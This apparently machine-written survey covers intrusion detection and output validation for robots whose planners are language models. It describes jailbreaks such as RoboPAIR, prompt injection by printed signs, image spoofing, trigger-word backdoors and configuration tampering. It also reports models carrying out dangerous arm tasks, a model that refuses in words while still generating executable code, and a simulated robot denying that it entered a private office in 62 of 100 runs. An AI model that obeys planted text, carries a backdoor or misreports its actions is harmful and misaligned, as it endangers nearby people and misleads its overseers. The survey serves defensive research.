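# Intrusion detection for robots controlled by language models, and the problem of validating model outputs

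## Robots that run on language models, and what intrusion detection means for them

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. An LLM-controlled robot gets its plans, code or commands from such a model, or from a related model that also takes images. This lets a nurse or a warehouse worker give the robot a task in ordinary words, without learning its programming interface. But it may also let an attacker move the robot against its owner's wishes just by putting words where the model will take them as input, whereas doing the same to a conventional robot generally requires breaking into the network or the software.

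Intrusion detection is the branch of computer security that detects unauthorised use of a system. Its standard methods are older than robots controlled by language models. Extending it to these robots means checking the model's inputs and outputs as well as network traffic. It also raises the problem of output validation, which is deciding whether a robot should carry out a model's output before it does so.

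### From an instruction to a movement

Robots accepted verbal commands before language models existed, but only from a fixed set. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) describes the older practice, in which a programmer wrote a library of skills and gave each one a text label. SayCan, an early system that used an LLM, kept the library and had the model suggest which skill suited a free-form request. In later systems, the model breaks a task into many subtasks or writes code for the robot.

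Robots that run on language models rarely rely on the model for everything. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of such robots, divides the robot into seven modules: perception, planning, policy (which turns a plan into the next action), kinematic control, execution by the hardware, the middleware that carries messages among these, and outside infrastructure such as cloud services. An LLM typically serves as the robot's planner.

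*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) follows an instruction through one such design, a ground robot that works with a nearby server and a language model in the cloud. An operator enters a task in the server's user interface. Software on the server converts camera frames and the robot's telemetry into a description of the scene. A prompt builder then joins the task, the scene description, notes saved from earlier steps and the standing safety rules into one prompt, so the operator's words and any words the camera has picked up reach the model in the same block of input. The model returns a plan to an orchestrator, a program that matches each step to a skill in the robot's library and sends the resulting commands over a wireless link. The robot's controller turns those commands into movement. Sensor data and status reports travel back to the server and enter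 the next prompt. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) explains that this feedback allows the planner to detect a failed step and correct the plan.

A controller cannot act on a paragraph of English, so designers have the model write its commands in a fixed format. This is often a function call in JSON, a text notation made of named fields and values. One field might hold the action "navigate" and another the destination "Station 101". *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) treats this as a constraint of the architecture, where only output that matches the format can be executed.

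Lee, Park and Kim (2026), in *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP*, used a language model to choose a robot's destination and conventional software to get it there. They connected two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to a simulated wheeled robot in a warehouse. Their software redrew the robot's map, normally an array of numbers, as an image with a metric grid and an arrow for the robot's position. The model picked a goal position from that image and an instruction such as "Go to the smallest room". Nav2, a standard navigation package, then planned the path, avoided obstacles and followed the route.

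Most such systems send messages over ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which is a software framework that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. A ROS 2 application consists of separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages over named channels, called topics. For example, a camera node publishes images to a topic, and any node that subscribes to the topic receives them. The official ROS 2 documentation, *Basic Concepts*, describes this mechanism as strongly typed and anonymous, meaning that each topic carries a declared type of message and a node can publish or subscribe to a topic without information about which other nodes use it.

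ROS 2 uses topics for continuous streams of data, services for requests that get one reply, and actions for jobs that take time, such as driving to a room. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) describes how an action works. A client node submits a goal, the server node accepts or rejects it, and progress reports follow until the goal succeeds, fails or is cancelled. ROS 2 builds each action from three services and two topics, and only a shared identifier links the messages about one goal. Software that monitors these five channels separately can't follow a goal from start to finish. It also can't stop a robot by blocking messages at random. If it blocks a progress report, the client misses an update and the robot keeps driving. Once the server has accepted a goal, stopping it requires a cancellation request with the right identifier.

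How much a monitor on ROS 2 can observe depends on where the model runs. In *LEO-RobotAgent* (2025), the model runs inside a ROS node, and dialogue, robot control, perception and tool feedback all pass over topics, so a monitor could in principle record the model's inputs as well as its commands. In the cloud design that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse, the model may call outside services while planning, and the robot's own server has no record of those exchanges.

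ROS 2 can authenticate nodes and messages, encrypt data and control access to topics, but *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2* (Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz, 2024) reports that all of these features are off by default and that developers often neglect them. Switching them on would shut out many impostors but do little about a misled planner, because the planner is still the right node sending an unaltered message to a topic it has permission to use.

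A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements, so it covers both the planning and policy modules in the scheme of Gong and colleagues. Unlike a planner, it need not produce a written plan that other software can inspect before the robot moves, so a checker may have only the inputs and a stream of small movements to examine.

### A delivery that changes destination

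For example, a nurse tells a hospital robot with a typical language-model planner to carry package P1 to Station 101. The planner produces three steps (pick up P1, drive to Station 101, release P1), and the second becomes a navigation goal in ROS 2. On the way, the robot's camera captures a wall notice redirecting deliveries to Station 103. The vision software transcribes the notice into the scene description, which becomes part of the next prompt, and the planner issues a new goal, Station 103.

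If someone put the notice there to divert the package, this is a prompt injection, an attack in which a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. But a ward manager may have put it up that morning because Station 101 is closed. The ROS 2 messages are the same in both cases. The usual node sends a valid goal over the usual channels, for a place the robot visits every day, and the robot drives there at its normal speed. The two cases differ in whether someone entitled to change the destination did so, and the navigation goal doesn't include that information.

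### What an intrusion detection system does

The usual definition of intrusion detection comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, Radack (2007) defines it as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of violations, or imminent threats of violation, of security policies, acceptable-use policies or standard security practices. An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that automates this process, and an intrusion prevention system can also try to stop the incidents it detects. Radack's causes of incidents include authorised users who misuse their privileges and people who make honest mistakes, such as typing the wrong address and trying to connect to someone else's machine. The definition therefore covers policy violations even when no outsider got in, so it includes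 the diverted package if the hospital has a policy on who may redirect a delivery.

Official guidance has changed little since. NIST published its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* in 2007 and drafted a revision in 2012, but never finished it. It has since retired the draft, saying that the comments it had gathered no longer applied to the relevant technologies or threat models.

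*ROSpace* (Puccetti, Nardi and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main parts of an IDS as a monitor that collects data from the running system and a detector that classifies it as legitimate or malicious. Detectors work in one of three classic ways, and *RobResilience* (Imrell, Miotto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the strengths and weaknesses of each for machines that act on the physical world.

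Signature detection compares events with a dictionary of known attacks. It raises few false alarms, but it misses any attack that isn't in the dictionary, which somebody has to keep current. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) describes an intrusion detector for robots with one component of this type and another that looks for unusual behaviour. The signature component ran acceptably fast, while the other took longer and was more prone to false alarms.

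Anomaly detection, the method behind that slower component, flags departures from normal behaviour, which the detector usually learns from recordings. It needs no list of attacks, and it suits conventional robots because many of them follow deterministic patterns of communication and motion, as *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) observes. Training data are harder to find. *Securing Swarms* (2025), which applies anomaly detection to swarms of ROS 2 machines, attributes the small amount of work on intrusion detection for ROS 2 partly to a shortage of suitable datasets. Puccetti and colleagues produced one by recording a ROS 2 system for four days and repeatedly attacking it between periods of normal running. The system, cameras and processing software on a tram carriage, was similar to a robot but not strictly one. Some of the six attacks gathered information about the system and others overloaded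 it. The dataset has more than 30 million data points, each with 482 measurements taken from the operating system, the network and ROS 2. Even with better data, anomaly detection can miss an attack that looks normal.

In specification-based detection, people write down what the system may do, and the detector flags any violation. *Deep transfer learning for intrusion detection in industrial control networks* (2023) explains that a human expert defines normal behaviour in this approach, whereas a learning algorithm defines it in anomaly detection. Imrell and colleagues report that specifications miss few attacks, work from the first day without training and can catch new attacks, but people have to do the work of writing them. Paltrinieri and Ferrando built an example for a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. Their rule allows the robot to drive only while the arm is in a safe position,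 and it forbids new arm movements or opening the gripper while the robot is driving. A monitor between the nodes checks each goal and sends a properly formed rejection if the goal is forbidden, so that the client does not keep waiting. They did not need to change the navigation or arm software.

Detectors of all these types, as now built for robots, would probably miss the diverted package. A dictionary can't list every possible wording of a notice. Station 103 is a normal destination and the arm is safely folded, so neither is likely to raise an alert. A specification could catch the diversion, but only if it described the mission, meaning the task an authorised person gave the robot and the actions, objects, places and times permitted for it.

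### Language models as analysts and as suspects

"LLM intrusion detection" has two meanings. Most work under that label uses language models to look for attacks in network traffic and other security data, which is the less useful meaning here. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, survey the use of language models to analyse security data, explain decisions and automate responses, and propose a central LLM to coordinate the other tools. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) cites LLM-based detectors for system logs, household devices, vehicles and 5G networks.

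An LLM-aware intrusion detector for a robot treats the robot's language model as suspect. It uses what the model received, what it produced and what its operators authorised, as well as network traffic. The detector need not contain a language model. For example, one small part of it could compare each navigation goal with a short list of permitted destinations. In some designs, however, a second language model rates the first one's plans, so language models are both doing the monitoring and being monitored.

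### Five questions to ask of an output

Nagaraja and colleagues treat the planner as an "untrusted advisor", whose output should not be presumed safe, correct or within policy. Yet the design they analyse does little to check that output. The orchestrator confirms that a plan has valid syntax and sends it on, without testing whether speeds and waypoints fall within safe limits. It also has no record of what the mission permits. "Validating the output" can mean at least five different checks, and the syntax check this design performs is the easiest of them.

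Checking whether an output is well formed requires only the output and a grammar. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a small model, Llama 3 8B, turns an instruction into a structured command, and a parser checks the command against the elements allowed for that type of action. If the check fails, the system sends the model its earlier answer and the parser's error message, and prompts it to try again. This loop corrects only the command's form, so a goal naming Station 103 passes on the first try.

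Another check is whether the robot can execute the output within its limits. For this, the checker also needs the robot's specifications, such as which skills exist, how fast the wheels may turn, and which places are on the map. The check incidentally adds some security. Huang and colleagues note that jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, often fail on robots when the attacker uses methods designed for chatbots, because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that do not exist. In the station 103 example, the output passes this check because the station exists and the robot can reach it.

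Whether an action is physically safe depends on the state of the world at that moment. "Move forward" is harmless in an open room but, as Huang and colleagues point out, catastrophic near a cliff or a person. The checker can't determine this from the text alone, so it needs live sensor data. The rule about the folded arm is a check of this kind. If the corridor is clear, Station 103 passes again.

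To decide whether a goal is authorised, the checker needs the mission and some record of who may change it. If the nurse's order named Station 101 and nobody with authority has amended it, the new goal is unauthorised, even if it is well formed, feasible and safe.

The last question, whether the output is what the person meant, is the hardest, and it arises even without an attacker. When Lee and colleagues told their robot to go to the smallest room, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in 26 of 30 trials and GPT-5.5 in 28. In the failures, the model had mistaken a corridor for a room or misjudged the rooms' sizes. Each wrong goal was still a place on the map that the navigation software could accept, and the operator had asked for the trip. Both models succeeded in all 30 trials of another task, which was to find a fire extinguisher from an indirect request when the robot's notes already recorded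 its location. Hunt and colleagues observe that some instructions are ambiguous until one considers the situation in which they were given.

The mission a user authorised can also differ from what the user meant. Suppose the notice in the hospital is genuine and the nurse, who has not seen it, would want P1 to go wherever deliveries now go. A detector that blocks Station 103 would then enforce the mission correctly but prevent the robot from doing what the nurse wanted.

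## The attacks to detect and the traces they leave

A workable definition of an intrusion, in keeping with NIST's emphasis on policy violations, is any attempt, successful or not, to change what the robot does without the authority to do so. This includes orders from an authorised user that the site's policy forbids. As the diverted hospital delivery showed, neither the robot's movements nor a network break-in can define an intrusion. A dangerous mistake that the model makes by itself is not an intrusion, although something should still stop the robot.

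### Where attacks enter

Nagaraja and colleagues looked for entry points by drawing their robot, its nearby server and its cloud model as a diagram of data flows. They found six places where data cross into or out of the server or the robot:

- the interface where operators enter tasks
- the connection to the cloud model
- the video feed from a camera mounted elsewhere in the building
- the exchange with outside services, such as a map provider
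- the wireless link between server and robot
- the robot's own contact with its surroundings, through sensors and motors

They sorted the threats at these crossings into three categories. Conventional cyber threats include stolen passwords and altered network traffic. Adversarial threats are inputs crafted to make a machine-learning model misperceive something. Conversational threats use words to misdirect the language model. The categories overlap, and the wireless link is open to all three. An attacker could alter a command in transit, distort the sensor data coming back, or place a written instruction in front of the robot's camera. The camera image would then carry that instruction over the link and into the next prompt. A detector that checks only for altered packets would miss it, because the robot sends the image unaltered.

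The analysis also follows three attacks from the point of entry to the robot's movement. In the simplest, a malicious operator types a harmful instruction, the model turns it into a plan, and the server sends the plan to the robot because its syntax is valid. In the second, the building's camera captures planted text, and the vision software passes it to the model as part of the scene description. In the third, an outside service that the cloud model consults returns planted text. The server has no access to that exchange, so its logs contain an ordinary prompt and an unsafe plan but not the text that connects them.

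Planted text can also outlast the attack. If the server saves it to session memory, the prompt builder may retrieve it in later planning cycles. An investigator would need the history of that memory as well as the latest prompt to trace the resulting command to its cause.

Nagaraja and colleagues did not test any of this on a robot. They also excluded poisoned training data and other tampering with the model before delivery, so their crossings do not cover backdoors. The table below adds these attacks and lists the evidence each class of attack could leave. Much of that evidence exists only if someone arranges to keep it. No component in the design they analysed keeps logs protected against tampering, and the cloud provider supplies no proof of which output its model produced.

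| Attack | Where it enters | What it changes | What a detector could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Operator's text or voice channel | Whether the model refuses | Refused requests that return in new words; a spoken refusal alongside an executable command |
| Injection by sign or sound | Camera, microphone or outside service | Which instructions the model follows | Words in the scene that match a change of plan; an explanation that mentions them |
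| False label or altered image | Surroundings or video feed | What the model takes an object to be | Disagreement between sensors; a sudden loss of sharpness |
| Backdoor | Training, or a controller bought from a third party | The response to a hidden trigger | A step unrelated to the order; sometimes a strange word in the order |
| Tampering on the cloud link | Network between server and model | The prompt or plan in transit | A new server address or certificate; different records at the two ends |
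| Replaced configuration | Management interface | The model's standing instructions | A changed file, an unexpected restart, a request from an unfamiliar device |

### Jailbreaks, and harmful requests that need none

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known jailbreak experiment on robots in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*. They found that robots' language models refused direct requests for harmful actions. They then built RoboPAIR, an automated method in which one language model keeps rewording the request while two others score each reply, one for harmfulness and one for whether the robot could execute it. They tested it on three systems that gave an attacker different degrees of access: a self-driving model from NVIDIA with public internals, a wheeled Clearpath robot with a GPT-4o planner, and a commercial robot dog, the Unitree Go2, that they could reach only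 by voice. RoboPAIR and several simpler methods often had a success rate of 100%.

RoboPAIR ran for at most ten rounds, so an attacker using it directly on a robot might leave several refused requests before the one that works. The requests would be readable, because the method doesn't rely on strings of gibberish. A detector could look for a user who keeps rewording a refused request. But an attacker who rehearsed on another robot of the same model would leave only the final request on the target.

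BadRobot, an early study of jailbreaks on robots, identified a weakness that leaves another trace. As Huang and colleagues describe it, a model may refuse a command in words and still generate the code that carries it out. A monitor that reads only the conversation would record a successful refusal, but one that also reads the generated code could detect the mismatch and raise an alarm.

Some jailbreaks are unnecessary with more recent models. In September 2026 Robocurve, a company that tests robot safety, published RoboHarm, in which researchers simply asked models to do dangerous things with a pair of robot arms. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll. On the other four tasks, which included putting a screwdriver into a toaster, Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra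 together attempted the task in 158 of 160 trials. A third model, Ai2's MolmoAct2, never refused, but Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* notes that it cannot refuse in language. The test used only one wording per task and five scenes, so the exact rates may not carry over to other settings.

A jailbreak detector would have found nothing in these trials, because the requests were not disguised and few were refused. If an authorised user gives such an order, the only violation is the order itself, so the detector has to compare it with what that user is allowed to ask for.

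### Instructions in the robot's surroundings

An attacker can inject a prompt through a printed note in the robot's view, without access to the operator's channel. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested this on a sorting task in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They photographed a real workspace containing toy fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. Each model received a photograph and an order, and returned the item to pick, the basket to use, a list of steps and a short explanation. They used 20 attack notes and one harmless note, each in three layouts and with three phrasings of the order. With ten repeats on each of three models, this came to 5,670 trials.

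The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused a wrong placement of the kind the attackers wanted. The averages conceal large differences between types of note:

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
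| False claim of authority | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Direct contradiction of the order | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |

The ranges cover the three phrasings of the order. Notes that stated a new sorting rule worked only when the operator's order also stated one. A more explicit order therefore gave no general protection, and on GPT-4o and Gemini the attacks succeeded most often overall with the most explicit phrasing.

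The models' explanations were useful evidence, since they mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks. But the paper's percentages imply that in about 870 failed attacks across the three models, the explanation mentioned the note and rejected it. A mention therefore shows that the model took in the text, but a detector must still check whether the plan changed. The paper wrongly states that Qwen complied whenever it mentioned the note. Its own figures imply about 345 explicit rejections by Qwen and only 90 successful attacks.

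A detector could also check whether text influenced a plan by running the planner again with the text masked. When Samarakoon and colleagues masked all text in the images, no attack succeeded in 5,400 trials. Masking text permanently would disable any robot that has to read medicine labels or shelf numbers, but a detector could mask it only in the extra run. A single different answer would be weak evidence of an attack, because models' answers also vary without one. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) put the same questions about video clips to GPT-5.5 twice and got matching answers on only 88.9% of clips in one task and 90.0% in the other. The detector would therefore need to compare several runs with the text and several without it.

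The sorting study used still photographs and no robot moved. Work on CHAI, a method that optimises both the wording and the appearance of a sign, comes closer to real use. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that CHAI made a simulated drone land on a crowded roof in 68.1% of trials, and that success reached 92% in a simulation where the drone's decisions affected what it saw next. Attacks on a driving model succeeded 81.8% of the time. The signs also worked on a small robotic car in good and bad lighting, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026).

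*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 vision-language models for wearable devices and found that stronger reasoning did not necessarily make a model more resistant to instructions in an image. The attacks worked best when the model had to make a judgement or tell the user what to do, which is close to what a robot's planner does all the time.

There is less evidence about attacks through sound. Samarakoon and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration that instructions embedded in audio can bypass defences that inspect only text. These attacks are a worse problem than signs for a robot that takes spoken orders. A detector can treat all text on walls as coming from someone other than the operator, but a voice from a loudspeaker reaches the robot through the same microphone as the operator's voice. A transcript alone wouldn't distinguish the two voices, so the log would also need evidence of who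 was speaking.

### False labels and altered images

Some attacks on perception contain no instructions. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied printed text that makes a household robot mistake one object for another. The planner may then carry out the requested action on the wrong object. Searching the scene for commands would not detect such an attack.

In November 2026 Robocurve published RoboSpoof, which tested how much a model's refusals depend on what it can see. Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), a news report in Arabic, describes the design. Two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google each controlled two robot arms through three low-resolution cameras. The researchers gave them five dangerous tasks and repeated each one 12 times per model under three conditions. The images were clear, blurred to imitate a lens in poor condition, or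 altered with AI to hide the danger, for example by replacing a doll with an apple or a toaster with a cooking pot.

That made 900 trials, 300 for each condition. The models attempted the dangerous task in 81 trials with clear images (27%), 263 with blurred images (about 88%) and 291 with altered images (97%), according to the Japanese news site ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026). The rate for clear images is much lower than in RoboHarm, but the models and tasks differed, and Arab48 implies that these models had instructions not to carry out harmful tasks.

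In the doll task, the order was to stab the object on the table. If the altered image shows an apple, the model has no reason to refuse, so the failure lies in the image it received. The results for blurred images are more worrying. The models couldn't tell what the object was and could have stopped for that reason, but they usually went ahead.

In both conditions, the evidence a detector needs is in the images rather than the text. Replacing a doll with an apple requires control of the video feed, and comparing the feed with an untouched camera or a depth sensor might expose the change. Blur is easy to measure, but a thumbprint on the lens can also cause it, and the image doesn't show whether an attacker was responsible.

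### Backdoors

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a robot's planner without changing the main language model. Companies often adapt a general model to a particular job by training a small set of extra parameters. The attacker either supplies poisoned data for this training or does the training themselves. The planner then works normally until someone adds a trigger word to an order.

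The team at Binghamton University tested seven language models with two triggers each. The triggers produced the harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases, and the models' accuracy on ordinary orders stayed at 99.4% or higher. When the team planted ten triggers in one model, even the least reliable worked 97.5% of the time, while unrelated words set off the backdoor in 2.5% of cases. The largest of the seven models had about 8 billion parameters, making it much smaller than today's leading models.

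Ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss such a backdoor, because a buyer could watch the robot complete hundreds of household tasks without saying the trigger. The risk is greatest for companies that buy a trained model. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that this practice is common in robotics.

The team demonstrated the attack on a real arm with a toy knife and presented the work at the 2026 IROS robotics conference. The robot, which Popular Science also describes, brought an apple to a cutting board and picked up the knife as asked, then moved the knife toward a model hand beside the board. Only the last step of the plan was wrong. A detector could catch it by comparing each step with the user's command, which didn't mention a hand. Looking for the trigger is less promising, because a strange word at the end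 of a command may also be a product name or a transcription error, and an attacker with ten triggers can switch between them.

The trigger may not be in the order at all. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor hidden in the standing instructions of a robot controller sold as an online service, which activated after the robot had performed a particular sequence of three movements. In simulations with three kinds of four-legged robot and three language models, the attack succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials in every configuration but one, where it succeeded in 9. The researchers inserted the sequence into the robot's history themselves, so these figures do not show how often it would arise in normal use. The malicious command was to stop, which would look like caution.

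This attack leaves nothing unusual in the user's order or the sensor data. The most direct evidence is the hidden instruction, written in plain language, but the provider holds it and the customer can't read it. The customer's logs could still link the behaviour to the movements that came before it, if they include the robot's action history and the failure happens more than once.

### Tampering with the connection or the configuration

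An attacker on the network between the robot's server and the cloud can replace the language model's answer without tampering with the model. Nagaraja and colleagues also describe a variant that redirects the server to an impostor, which returns plans the attacker has chosen. Conventional security tools are well suited to detecting these attacks, which may show up as an unfamiliar address or certificate. If the attacker avoids those signs, the remaining evidence is a difference between the plan the model generated and the plan the server received. The operator can't compare the two while the provider offers no signed record of its outputs.

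Status reports need the same protection as commands. An attacker who alters them can make the planner proceed as if the robot had avoided an obstacle when it hadn't, or hide unsafe movement from a human supervisor. A detector that relied on these reports would be misled too, so it would be safer to take the robot's position from an independent source, such as a fixed camera.

Attackers can also change the instructions a model receives before any conversation begins. Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, tested a small consumer robot, the Reachy Mini Lite. They first tried 11 handwritten prompt injections, and none worked. Then they used the robot's management interface, which accepted changes from any device on the same network without a password, to replace the standing instructions sent to the cloud model at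 the start of each session. The attack worked from both the host computer and another device. The change took less than two seconds and survived a restart.

The visible effect was mild. The robot began to answer in French in one test and Spanish in the other. The team did not verify more serious uses, such as spying through the camera. Eleven prompts are too few to show that the model resists injection in general, but the result shows that such resistance would not have helped, because the model was following instructions it treated as legitimate.

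The same weakness is common in hobby projects. Akingbola and colleagues examined 59 public code repositories and found 12 genuine robot or embodied-agent applications, 11 of which they could read. Ten of those 11 let anyone who could reach them change their state without logging in. The researchers do not claim that commercial products are equally exposed.

This attack leaves clear traces outside the conversation, including a request to the management interface, a changed instruction file and a new model session. Akingbola and colleagues recommend requiring a login, logging the address each change came from, notifying the operator at once, and storing a keyed checksum of the file at installation so that later edits can be detected. One of their failed injections should also raise an alarm. The robot's model accepted a false claim that the speaker was an administrator and saved it to memory.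 Nothing harmful followed in that session, but the claim remained available to later ones.

### Attack, fault or unusual request

An attack, a model error and a legitimate task can all produce the same command, in the same format and over the same channel. For example, a household robot's planner might issue a command to carry a kitchen knife to the living room because someone planted a note telling it to, because the model misunderstood an order to bring a toy to a toddler, or because a parent is sitting there with a birthday cake to cut.

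The mistaken version is plausible. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when the scenarios were written questions, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a home. Smaller errors can occur with less provocation, and Huang and colleagues report that robots can behave differently when a user replaces "pick up" with "grab".

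A gate can stop the robot from handing a knife to a toddler without identifying the cause. The action is dangerous whether it comes from an attacker, a model error or a careless adult, and diagnosing the cause first would only delay the block. The cause matters more when the action is physically harmless, as with the package sent to Station 103, because then the only thing wrong with the action is that nobody with authority asked for it.

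Whether the robot stopped because of a fault, an attack or an unusual request also affects what should happen next. After an ordinary fault, the operator might clean the lens, restart the robot and try again. Doing the same after an attack could let the attack happen again, because the malicious note is still on the wall, the planted text is still in memory, or the replaced instructions have survived the restart. It makes sense to ask the user to confirm an unusual request, but the question has to go through another channel if an attacker may have taken over the user's account.

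To separate the cases, a detector needs provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from. In the knife example, it could check whether the order came from a logged-in parent or from words seen by the camera. The robot's own account is a poor substitute for this record. In another simulation by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

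Provenance helps least with backdoors. The log would contain a normal order from an authorised person, followed by a plan that doesn't fit it, and an ordinary mistake would leave the same record. Replaying the identical input many times in a simulator could help to tell a backdoor from a mistake. The MuTRAP triggers worked almost every time, whereas Haiku made its mistake with the knife in fewer than a third of runs. For a backdoor like the one in *Silent Sabotage*, the replay would have to include the robot's earlier movements as well as the order.

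## What existing robot intrusion detectors catch and miss

Most existing intrusion detectors for robots monitor network traffic, the operating system, ROS 2 messages or the robot's motion, so they can catch some of the attacks described above, such as a redirected cloud connection or an unfamiliar device changing the robot's settings. Attacks through the planner's inputs leave much less evidence in these places.

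### Rules about nodes and messages

RIPS, the intrusion prevention system that Soriano-Salvador and colleagues built for ROS 2, lets an administrator write rules about what the robot's programs may do. *Towards a Robotic Intrusion Prevention System* (Martín, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues, 2024) explains why they didn't rely on a conventional network detector, which can stop low-level attacks on communication but can't properly inspect robot messages or respond by changing how the robot behaves.

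RIPS consists of a monitor and a rule engine. The monitor joins the robot's network as an ordinary ROS 2 node. Every half second, by default, it lists the running nodes, the topics, and each topic's publishers and subscribers. It also reads the messages on any topics the rules require. The engine checks this information against the rules, each with a condition and a series of actions. For example, a rule can raise the alert level and sound a siren if a camera topic has more than four subscribers. Other conditions search a message for a known pattern of bytes, pass it to an outside program for analysis, or react to an alert from Snort, a conventional network detector.

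The administrator defines the alert levels and links each one to a System Mode, a preset configuration of the robot's software. A mode might switch off the camera, keep the robot out of part of a room or stop it completely. Robots already use modes like these for safety, for example to slow down when a person comes near. By default, the system can raise the alert level, but a person has to lower it.

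The team tested RIPS on a TIAGo robot acting as a party receptionist, a standard RoboCup@Home competition task that involved more than 56 nodes and 213 topics. In one attack, an unauthorised node subscribed to the robot's camera. RIPS switched the camera off after the intruder received 24 frames on average, or 0.8 seconds of video. Listing the nodes every 0.1 seconds reduced this to about 6 frames.

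In another attack, a malicious video-recording node ordered the robot into a restricted area. Any node that gives a navigation order has to subscribe to the topic that reports the robot's progress, so the rule checked whether the recording node subscribed to it. RIPS responded in 0.83 seconds on average, during which the robot could travel about 1.2 metres at top speed. In the last attack, the same node published a message containing known malicious code, which RIPS recognised by its bytes.

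RIPS responded more slowly when it watched more topics. It took about 0.15 seconds to respond to the malicious code when reading one topic. When it read nearly all of them, the average rose to 3.8 seconds, but the median was 1.1 seconds, so a few runs must have been very slow. At top speed the robot would travel 5.7 metres in 3.8 seconds, which is more than the 3 metres the paper gives as its worst case. Subscribing to one topic, a stream of 3D camera data, slowed the whole application, so the team had to exclude it.

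The navigation rule checks which node sent the command but not the destination. The RIPS prototype inspects only topics, but ROS 2 sends a navigation goal through a service. The team plans to add services and actions, but RIPS would still need something to compare the destination with.

### Detectors trained on recorded attacks

Puccetti and colleagues trained two detectors on ROSPaCe, their dataset from the tram carriage. Three of the dataset's six attacks are general network attacks. The other three exploit ROS 2 itself by listing the running nodes, crashing a node, or redirecting a node so that incoming traffic overloads it.

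The researchers shuffled all the data points and tested XGBoost, which learns from labelled examples, on 40% of them. It caught 99.7% of the attack data points, and 99.8% of its alarms were real. Isolation Forest, which needs no labels, caught 89.5%, and 94.2% of its alarms were real. Precision, the share of alarms that were real, looks high because 78% of the data points came from attacks. These figures imply that Isolation Forest flagged about a fifth of the normal data points.

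The researchers then ran a more realistic test of XGBoost. They kept each attack in time order and allowed the detector to flag at most one normal data point in 10,000. An attack counted as detected if XGBoost flagged any part of it.

| Attack | Target | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Flood, using the Nmap tool | General network | 8 of 8 |
| System discovery, using Nmap | General network | 160 of 162 |
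| Flood, using the Metasploit tool | General network | 65 of 105 |
| Listing the nodes | ROS 2 | 5 of 78 |
| Crashing a node | ROS 2 | 3 of 40 |
| Redirecting a node | ROS 2 | 2 of 78 |

XGBoost missed about 95% of the attacks on ROS 2. The test on shuffled data concealed this because it counted data points instead of attacks. An Nmap flood produced about 400,000 data points on average, while an attack that redirected a node produced 24. Shuffling may also have helped the detector by putting nearly identical moments from one attack into both the training and the test data.

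Labelling attacks on every new robot takes a lot of work. *Securing Swarms* aimed to avoid this by training a detector on labelled network attacks against a water-tank testbed and transferring it to the ROSPaCe dataset without labels. Two neural networks, one for each dataset, convert sequences of 25 records into a shared form. A third network learns to identify which dataset each sequence came from, while training adjusts the first two to make this difficult. The detector then sorts the sequences into two clusters, normal and attack. Despite the title, the researchers did not test it on a swarm.

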